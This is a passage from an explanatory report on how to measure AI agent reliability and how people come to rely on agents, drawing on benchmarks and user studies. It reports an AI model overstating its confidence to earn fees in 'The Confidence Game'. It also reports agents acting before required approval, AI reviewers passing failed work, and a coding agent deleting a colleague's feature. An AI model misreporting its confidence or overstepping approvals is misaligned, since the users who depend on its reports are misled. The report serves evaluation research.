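Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate these measures from n runs of a task, c of which succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of simple questions, use the formulas

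pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, its pass^4 on that task is only 0.33, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the failure.

Once the bookkeeper has checked the steady agent on each of the ten tasks, she knows which two it fails. She would then do those two herself and leave the other eight unchecked. With the times from the earlier worked example (an hour to do a task by hand, five minutes to brief the agent, ten minutes to check its work and ten hours lost to an unnoticed failure), that takes an average of 16 minutes per task. The erratic agent has no task that she can safely leave unchecked. If she checks everything and redoes the failures by hand, she spends an average of 27 minutes per task. She could also easily misjudge the erratic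 agent, because it has about an even chance of completing any given task three times in a row.

The average success rate would be all she needed if she had to treat every task alike. With either agent, checking everything would take 27 minutes per task, and checking nothing would take 125.

The erratic agent's failures are worth retrying, unlike the steady agent's. If she briefs the erratic agent again and checks each new attempt until one succeeds, she spends just under 19 minutes per task, not much more than with the steady agent. Judging it by pass^k is therefore too strict when retries are quick and a check reliably catches failures. A programmer who can test each attempted fix in seconds, for example, would find pass@k more useful.

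Many agents don't get a second try, though. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoworkerBench* that an agent at work can't repeat a day three times and keep the best result, because its emails and promises reach people as it goes. For that kind of work, pass^k is the better guide, with k close to the number of times the user will rely on the agent before anyone checks its work.

### Are real agents steady or erratic?

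Real agents fall between these extremes. CoworkerBench gives an agent a job for a day in a simulated organisation, where other language models play its colleagues. The benchmark has 100 tasks across 60 occupations. The technical work is easy, but the agent has to know whose approval it needs and what it may tell whom. In one task, the agent is a television programming director rescheduling a local show, and it must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. In three runs of this task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right once and made the offer too early twice.

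GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. An agent with a 68.2% chance of passing each task on any run would pass about 97% at least once and 32% all three times, so GPT-6.2 Astra is more consistent than that. But on a third of the tasks, it passed some runs and failed others.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen also often solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in a standard set. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only 36% all ten times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how a GPT-5 agent did on software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours.

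| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Sometimes succeeded | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, office work | 3 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-5, operating a computer | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-5, software tasks | 6 | about a third | about a third | about a third |

More runs give an agent more chances to produce a mixed record, so the rows aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

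The CoworkerBench figures don't estimate how often an agent would fail in an ordinary office either. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and a run counts as a failure if the agent misses any of several checks. Professionals who did some of the same workdays without AI passed every check on only 6.2% of them, though they were new to the company and worked with a clock running at eight times normal speed. So the agent's 50% doesn't mean that a person would have been more reliable.

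Some of this inconsistency comes from the instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first tried removing the randomness from how models choose their words, which made two smaller models more consistent and a third less consistent. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success helped more. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. It rose slightly less when the agent kept the original instructions but could retry up to five times after being told only that it had failed. The researchers took the clarifications from the benchmark's grading scripts, so most users couldn't write instructions as good. Still, a user whose agent seems erratic could try more specific instructions before giving up on it.

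### Does a steady failure tell the user where to be careful?

The bookkeeper could work around the steady agent because she could recognise the two tasks it failed. Working around an agent is harder when it fails on one item and succeeds on another that looks the same.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers every variant in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

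| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single answer but averaged 86% on the strict measure. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points on single answers to 29.4 points on the strict measure.

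GPT-6.2 Astra is close to a steady agent on this test. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. But among the 12 best models, failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. A user who saw a model miscount the mugs would learn little about whether it would miscount them in a slightly different picture.

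Broad types of task were a better guide. Misreading images caused about 73% of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Hydrogen met the strict standard on 93% of the families that tested arithmetic and simple procedures, but on only 48% of those that tested vision. A bookkeeper whose invoices arrive as scans couldn't learn of this weakness from the model's overall result of 69%. She might also guess wrongly which tasks the model does badly, since people did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on images, while the models did the reverse.

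These were single questions to a model with no tools, and the researchers chose them because models had got them wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail at everyday work. People correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, and many would probably make at least one mistake in 16 attempts.

### Four parts of reliability

Success on repeated runs is only one aspect of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

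| Part | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changes in wording, data formats and tools | Success rate after the change ÷ success rate before it, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
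| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

The steady agent scores 1 on consistency, and the erratic agent scores 0.36. An agent that always fails a task also counts as perfectly consistent on it, so the score means little without the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues also compare an agent's steps and resource use across runs.

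Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. Suppose the erratic agent reports 80% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but the bookkeeper still can't tell which tasks to check. If it instead reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.98, and she could check only the low-confidence tasks.

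The safety score can give very different agents similar scores. Suppose two agents each break a rule on 4% of tasks. One only puts files in the wrong folder, which counts as low severity (0.25), while the other permanently deletes them, which is high severity (1.0). Their scores are 0.99 and 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too.

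The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model did every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Over those 24 months, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

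Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most models also handled faulty tools and changed data formats well. Consistency lagged, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Users would have had a better idea of how often these models would fail, but not of which results to doubt on open-ended tasks.

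The slow progress on consistency may be partly due to how it is calculated. An agent that goes from never completing a hard task to completing it half the time becomes less consistent, although most users would prefer the improved agent. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 that contained errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### What happens when something changes midway?

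The changes in that study were mostly superficial, such as a different date format. The right action can also change during a task, for example if a customer pays while the bookkeeper's agent is preparing the reminders.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested coding agents in this kind of situation. They paused each agent partway through a task, saved its progress and continued from that point both with and without a change relevant to the task, such as a colleague's edit to the code or a tool that now worked differently. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate of 17 systems when nothing changed, at 67%, but succeeded 25% of the time when something did. Of the tasks it completed without a change, it completed fewer than a third with one.

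All 17 systems did worse after a change, but results varied widely with the kind of change. When a tool or login session changed, or when information the agent had already gathered went out of date, no system succeeded both with and without the change. When a user had edited the code, Kimi-K3 succeeded both ways 64% of the time, compared with 8% overall.

Part of the drop reflects extra requirements, since the agent often had to preserve a colleague's work as well as finish its own. That requirement seems fair, and users could easily overlook a failure to meet it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a collaborator had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed.

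The benchmark doesn't measure how often such changes happen. If they affected one task in ten, GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate would fall only from 67% to about 63%. Someone working alone on files that nobody else touches can mostly ignore the problem. A team whose members edit the same code all day would find the success rate on changed tasks more useful than the overall average.

### Will more capable agents be reliable anyway?

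Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They argue that reliability is therefore worth measuring separately until agents are close to perfect, even if that happens soon.

An average success rate near 100% guarantees that an agent will succeed on most tasks every time in a few attempts, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the average falls. If the average is p, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds k times out of k is at least 1 − k(1 − p). An agent that averages 99% succeeds three times out of three on at least 97% of tasks. For an agent that averages 80%, the guaranteed share is only 40%.

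Humanity's First Exam suggests that greater capability brings more consistency, at least on questions like the ones it used. The weakest model got almost every family of questions right at least once but only 19% right every time, a gap of 80 points. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap was under eight points. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning from its lowest setting to its highest also increased the share of families it got right every time, from 35% to 68%.

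Greater capability may not improve every kind of reliability at the same rate. In CoworkerBench, models that scored higher on a general capability index did better on most of the checks (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation with keeping confidences was only 0.30, which could be due to chance, and this result needs repeating because it comes from 36 checks and 15 models. More reasoning reduced failures to do something required by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. If the result on confidences holds up, a firm that gives an agent access to salaries or medical records shouldn't assume that the most capable model will be the best at keeping them private.

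High general scores don't guarantee acceptable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its capability index.

### How long a task can an agent handle reliably?

An average over tasks of mixed lengths also hides how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's time horizons account for task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts success 80% of the time, so it is always shorter.

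*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 50% horizon is useful to someone who checks all of the agent's work. In the worked example, delegating with checks is worthwhile above a success rate of 25%, so even tasks somewhat beyond the horizon could be worth handing over. But skipping the check makes sense only above 98.1%, and neither horizon shows how short a task must be for an agent to reach that rate.

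METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rates against the logarithm of task length. Extending that curve suggests that the agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 99% of the time, could be very short. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, its 99% horizon on such a curve would be about six minutes.

That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve may not hold so far from the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Even the 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one. METR (2026) found that the 80% horizon depended more on which tasks were in the test, and that errors in the estimated task lengths probably made it too low.

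The horizons may also be too long for a user's own work. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. Naam inferred the estimated horizons from a capability index, so some of the gap may come from that step. Even if most of it does, a user would be unwise to apply a published horizon to her own tasks without testing a few.

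### How many runs does it take to show that failures are rare?

The earlier rule of thumb, three divided by the failure rate f, approximates how many failure-free runs it takes to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. If failures are independent, the exact number is the smallest n for which (1 − f)ⁿ is 5% or less.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
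| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure. Many good agents wouldn't pass this test. One that fails on 0.5% of tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If an agent fails once, the tester needs about 470 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

Testing different tasks can reveal failures that repeating the same task can't. A tester could run the steady agent 300 times on a task it always completes and never discover the two it fails. Rabanser and colleagues' version of τ-bench has 26 tasks. Even if an agent succeeded on all 130 runs, a tester couldn't rule out that it always fails on 10% of similar tasks.

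Repeated runs cost money and take time. METR does about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model, at six per task, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. Barres and colleagues needed about 6,000 to compare 20 set-ups. A small firm choosing an invoicing agent can't afford that many, and benchmark developers who have to pay for every run may prefer to spend their budget on more tasks rather than on repeating each one.

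But a tester doesn't need many repeats to find out whether an agent is erratic. If she runs each of 100 tasks twice, the erratic agent's two results will differ on about 32 of them, while the steady agent's will never differ. After that, she will usually learn more from new tasks than from a third run of the old ones.

Proving that failures are rare is harder to do with little effort. A user who already checks every task collects evidence without extra work, but slowly if she delegates only one task a day. A developer could collect it much faster by pooling results from many users, provided that they use the same version of the agent for similar work and that someone checks the results.

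### What would a useful report contain?

A prospective user needs results for each type of task she might delegate. For each type, she needs to know how often the agent succeeds, whether it succeeds repeatedly, what goes wrong when it fails and how likely she is to notice. A report on an invoicing agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Task | One run succeeds | All five runs succeed | Typical failure | Failures a bookkeeper caught in a ten-minute check |
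|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy amounts from typed invoices | 99% | 98% | One wrong amount | 40% |
| Copy amounts from scans | 90% | 86% | Several wrong amounts | 70% |
| Match payments to invoices | 90% | 62% | Paid invoice marked unpaid | 80% |
| Prepare and send reminders | 97% | 90% | Reminder to a customer who has paid | 95%, if checked before sending |

A single score would reduce all of this to 94%. In the table, the agent is equally accurate at reading scans and matching payments, but the two tasks need different handling. It mostly fails on the same scans each time, so the bookkeeper could find out what those have in common and enter them herself. Its payment matching is inconsistent, so she could run that step twice and check only the invoices where the results differ, though she would miss any mistake it made both times. She should approve reminders before they go out. Wrong amounts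 from typed invoices are rare, but she would miss most of them, so how much to check depends on what a wrong amount would cost her.

The report should also give the agent's version, since a new model could change every percentage, and the number of different tasks behind each percentage. An agent that succeeds on 99 of 100 invoices could still have a true failure rate above 4%, while a 99% success rate on 10,000 invoices is a much more precise estimate.

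Benchmarks rarely measure how noticeable failures are, but they could by showing the agent's work to reviewers who don't have the answers. Barres and colleagues tried this with five AI models, asking each whether the agent had handled its workday well. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the failed runs. Some of the runs that models approved had failed a check that human reviewers considered fair. In 39% of these cases, the model described what the agent had done wrong but called it right. One model's review mentioned that the agent had offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager replied, but concluded that the agent had the authority to offer it. A firm that used one of these models to check its agent's work could easily conclude that the agent rarely overstepped. Estimating how many failures a user would catch herself would require repeating the test with people who know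 the job and have only as much time as she would.

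## What helps people rely on an agent as much as its performance warrants?

A report that breaks results down by task shows a user where an agent tends to fail, but she still has to decide whether to accept each piece of work. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts the agent's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers have tried many ways to help people do this, including warnings, confidence scores, explanations and approval steps. Most of these change how often people accept an AI's output, but few make people much better at spotting wrong output.

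### How to measure appropriate reliance

The simplest measures are the share of wrong outputs a user accepts (over-reliance) and the share of right outputs she rejects (under-reliance). Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and its user correctly redoes whatever she rejects.

| User | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Tasks right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
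| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Rejects ten outputs at random | 90 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 91 |
| Rejects the ten wrong outputs | 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100 |

Suppose three people use an agent that is right 90% of the time. The first accepts every output, and so is right 90% of the time without catching any errors. The other two each accept 90% of outputs, which matches the agent's success rate, but one catches every error and the other catches one in ten. An acceptance rate therefore can't show whether someone relies on the agent appropriately.

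A questionnaire can't show whether people rely on an agent as much as its performance warrants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out that people can also trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

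About half of those studies use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and answers again. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps the right answer when the AI was wrong. These measures leave out cases where her first answer and the AI's were both right, since accepting the AI's answer then takes no judgement. They are hard to apply to agents, because someone who hands over a task usually has no first answer.

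### Relying too much, or on the wrong things

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the bookkeeper and her agent each mark the same 100 invoices as paid or unpaid, and she then decides whose answer to use. They agree on 80 and are right about all of them. Of the other 20, ten are typed, and the agent is right about all ten. The remaining ten are scans, where the agent is right about two and she is right about eight.

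The calculation starts with a baseline, the best score she could get by always following either the agent or her own judgment. The agent gets 92 answers right and she gets 88, so the baseline is 92. The benchmark is the best score she could get from the information in front of her. It is 98, which she would reach by following the agent on typed invoices and her own judgment on scans.

Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the agent. The best level here is 50%. At any other level, she can't reach 98 even if she chooses the best cases in which to follow it, and the shortfall is her reliance loss. Any further loss is discrimination loss, which comes from following the agent on the wrong invoices.

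| Disagreements in which she follows the agent | Right answers | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 92 | 92 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 at random | 91 | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 at random | 90 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
| The 10 typed invoices | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

(To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is six invoices here.) A bookkeeper who follows the agent in ten disagreements chosen at random relies on it exactly as often as she should, but gets fewer invoices right than if she always followed it. She needs to know that the agent has trouble with scans, and advice to trust it more or to trust it less wouldn't help her.

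Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve people's performance, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more.

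### How well do doctors use a second opinion?

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulations with more than 300 medical professionals. Participants made a diagnosis from material such as knee scans, heart recordings or endoscopy videos, saw the opinion of an AI that was usually about 80% accurate, and then gave a final diagnosis. Their average score for appropriate reliance was 28%, and no simulation's score was above 39%.

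That score understates how well the participants did. It is a share of all cases, but a case in which the doctor and the AI are both right from the start counts only if the doctor becomes more confident. The AI contradicted the doctor's first diagnosis in 27% of cases, so a doctor who resolved every disagreement correctly, but whose confidence never changed, would score only about 27%.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their first diagnosis 72% of the time. The reported odds imply that they held firm roughly five times as often as they switched when they were right and the AI was wrong, and almost twice as often when they were wrong and the AI was right. Disuse was therefore the more common fault, although the AI's advice still raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average.

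Users of agents, by contrast, may well rely on them too much. These doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and many were specialists. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to process her invoices has no earlier answer to defend, so her position is closer to that of the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments who followed an adviser that was always wrong.

### Does it help to know how often a system is wrong?

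Telling people how an aid tends to err can raise their trust in it without improving their decisions. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, with an aid that marked suspected mines and was right 83% of the time. The aid raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines in one block of trials. In another block, it raised them on 24% but missed fewer mines. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants how they had set the aid.

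Those participants trusted the aid more, and the setting had less influence on how readily they reported a mine. But they were no better than the others at telling which images contained mines. Participants as a whole were right 81–82% of the time with the aid and 84% in their second block without it. The warning may also have misled those who received it. It put false alarms at 12% or 24% of all trials, but the true rates were half that, because half the images contained mines and so could not produce false alarms.

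Stating an overall success rate looked more useful in another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among the groups that saw an AI's verdict, the one that was also told the AI's accuracy did best. But the AI was so much better than the participants that even this group would have done better by always following it. An overall rate is most useful when the best policy is as simple as always following the AI.

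### When is an agent's own confidence useful?

An agent's confidence, even if well calibrated, can show a user which outputs to doubt only if it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. Even then, it may not separate successes from failures well enough to be worth using. Take the times from the worked example, where an unnoticed failure wastes ten hours, and suppose the agent fails on 10 of 100 tasks and reports high confidence on 80 of them. If one of those 80 fails, a user who checks only the other 20 spends an average of about 18 minutes per task, compared with 21 if she checks everything. If two of the 80 fail, her average rises to about 24 minutes, and she would do better to check everything.

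People don't always make much use of an AI's confidence signals. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers. The paper also cites a medical study in which diagnoses were more accurate when the AI showed its confidence. Raees and Papangelis list a study in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. These systems gave answers or advice, so the results may not carry over to agents that take actions. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as an open question whether users would judge an agent better from its measured reliability than from its own statements of confidence.

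### What if the agent gains from being used?

An agent's reports can also be misleading if it earns more by claiming to be confident. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task herself or pay an agent a fee to attempt it. The agent has an accurate estimate of its chance of success, which is either high or low, and reports one or the other. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user sees how it performs only on the tasks she delegates.

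Honest reporting can't last in this model if the agent maximises its fees. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent reported high confidence and then failed. The agent could then get more work by overstating its confidence, without hurting its reputation.

The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the agent would probably complete 64% of the tasks it reports high confidence on, compared with 50% of all tasks. If it reported honestly, that 64% would be 100%.

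In a second test, the model estimated its chance of answering mathematics questions correctly. When it was asked directly, its confidence averaged 82% and it got 73% of the questions right. When it played for fees, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right when the model was asked directly and 74% when it played for fees.

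Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the first test's reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit she would have gotten from an honest agent. If she knew how the agent distorts its reports, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were bluffs.

The users in this study were simulated, and the AI model was playing a game with stated payoffs, so the results don't show that agents on the market overstate their confidence for money. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive. In their theoretical model, refunding the fee for failed tasks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that overstated its confidence would still keep the fee whenever the task happened to succeed. The agent would also have to lose something when it failed.

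### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations seem better at persuading people to accept right advice than at helping them reject wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. An automated aid that was 65% or 90% reliable recommended one of the vehicles. Some participants saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, and others also saw how it had calculated them.

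Seeing the calculations raised how often participants correctly accepted the aid's recommendations from 88% to 94%, counting only cases where they also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Acceptance rose mainly among people with the less reliable aid, who made less use of its good advice when they couldn't see the calculations. But seeing the calculations didn't significantly change how often people rejected wrong recommendations. With the 90% reliable aid, they rejected 67% of wrong recommendations without the calculations and 65% with them.

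A more recent experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had a similar result. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some explanations make people rely on an AI more than they should. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who got explanations with examples were less likely than people who got no explanation to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The size of this effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval from 1% to about 25%). *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference overall between decisions made with and without explanations.

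An explanation should help more if it gives the user something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that people rely on an AI more appropriately when explanations show where and why it might fail. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites research in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, whereas sources could improve calibration. The bookkeeper can check whether a payment arrived if her agent links each "unpaid" label to the bank record, but a paragraph about how the agent matched the payments would mainly show her that its method sounds sensible.

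### Thinking first and practising on failures

Raees and Papangelis found better results for methods that make people put more effort into decisions, such as having them think before they see the AI's answer or giving them a second opinion. But *Does More Advice Help?* points out that making people think first can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who may have had little knowledge to draw on.

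These methods are also awkward to use with an agent. If the bookkeeper has to work out which customers have paid before she sees the agent's list, she has already done much of the job. But she could do this for a few invoices a week, which would take little time and show her some of the agent's mistakes.

Training that includes failures may help, since students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from an aid they had already seen fail. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which an exercise designed to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on it less overall without making them better at choosing when to rely on it, a distinction Guo and colleagues draw. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their impressions of an AI from one task to the next, so seeing an agent struggle with scans might also put a bookkeeper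 off using it for typed invoices. Training would probably work better if it showed successes and failures side by side and let people practise telling them apart. Feedback would probably help too, since it made people in Jones and colleagues' experiments less likely to follow a bad adviser.

### Does it help to see what an agent did?

Researchers have tried most of these remedies only on aids that give one recommendation at a time. An agent may take dozens of steps, and many agents show users a trace, or record, of those steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to present the trace of an agent that browses the web to answer questions.

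In an early test, participants used different summaries to judge whether the agent's answer was right. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer, since an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong row of a table.

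The researchers then built an interface around the list, with links to the evidence for each item, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged 37 of 48 correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one, not a meaningful improvement. They found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement, rating it 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

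This may be because the list repeated the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it suggests that a tidier account of an agent's work can make users more confident in a wrong answer.

### Does approving plans or steps help?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these experiments on agents, tested whether users judge an agent more accurately when they take part in its work. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone then said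 whether they trusted the plan and the result.

| | Neither | Corrects steps | Edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust matched the quality of the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trust matched the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Agent completed the task correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Taking part did not significantly change how well participants' trust matched the plans or the results. (The second row leaves out cases where editing had made the plan worse.) Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a participant who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50% on the first measure. Many participants seem to have done nearly that. On the tasks with flawed plans, their trust was right at most 27% of the time in any group.

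Letting people take part in the agent's work improved the results on some tasks and worsened them on others. The agent often chose a trip to Japan that didn't match the user's request, and letting people correct its steps raised its success rate on that task from 6% to 23%. Editing the plan also helped a little on a task where the agent's plan had merged two currency transactions. But editing lowered the average quality of plans that were already correct. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when participants couldn't intervene and 75% of the time when they could edit its plan. Taking part also increased participants' mental workload.

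The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old at the time, so its success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. Better models presumably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer errors to fix and more good plans that they could make worse. The remaining flaws may also be harder to see.

Another weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may not carry it out properly. In this experiment, the agent completed only 67% of tasks correctly even when the plan had the highest rating. Yet according to a study cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

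*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that reviewing steps as they happen lets users build trust from the agent's process, rather than only from its finished work. It suggests directing users' attention to steps that are uncertain or have large effects. That seems more promising than asking them to approve every step, but it depends on the agent flagging the right ones, which is the same problem as reporting its confidence accurately.

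People may want to approve an agent's actions even if doing so doesn't improve their judgement. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents and found that respondents often wanted an agent to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. The value of that approval still depends on what the person checks first. For example, the bookkeeper is more likely to notice a mistaken reminder if she reads the reminder itself and compares it with the bank record than if she approves the agent's plan for sending it.
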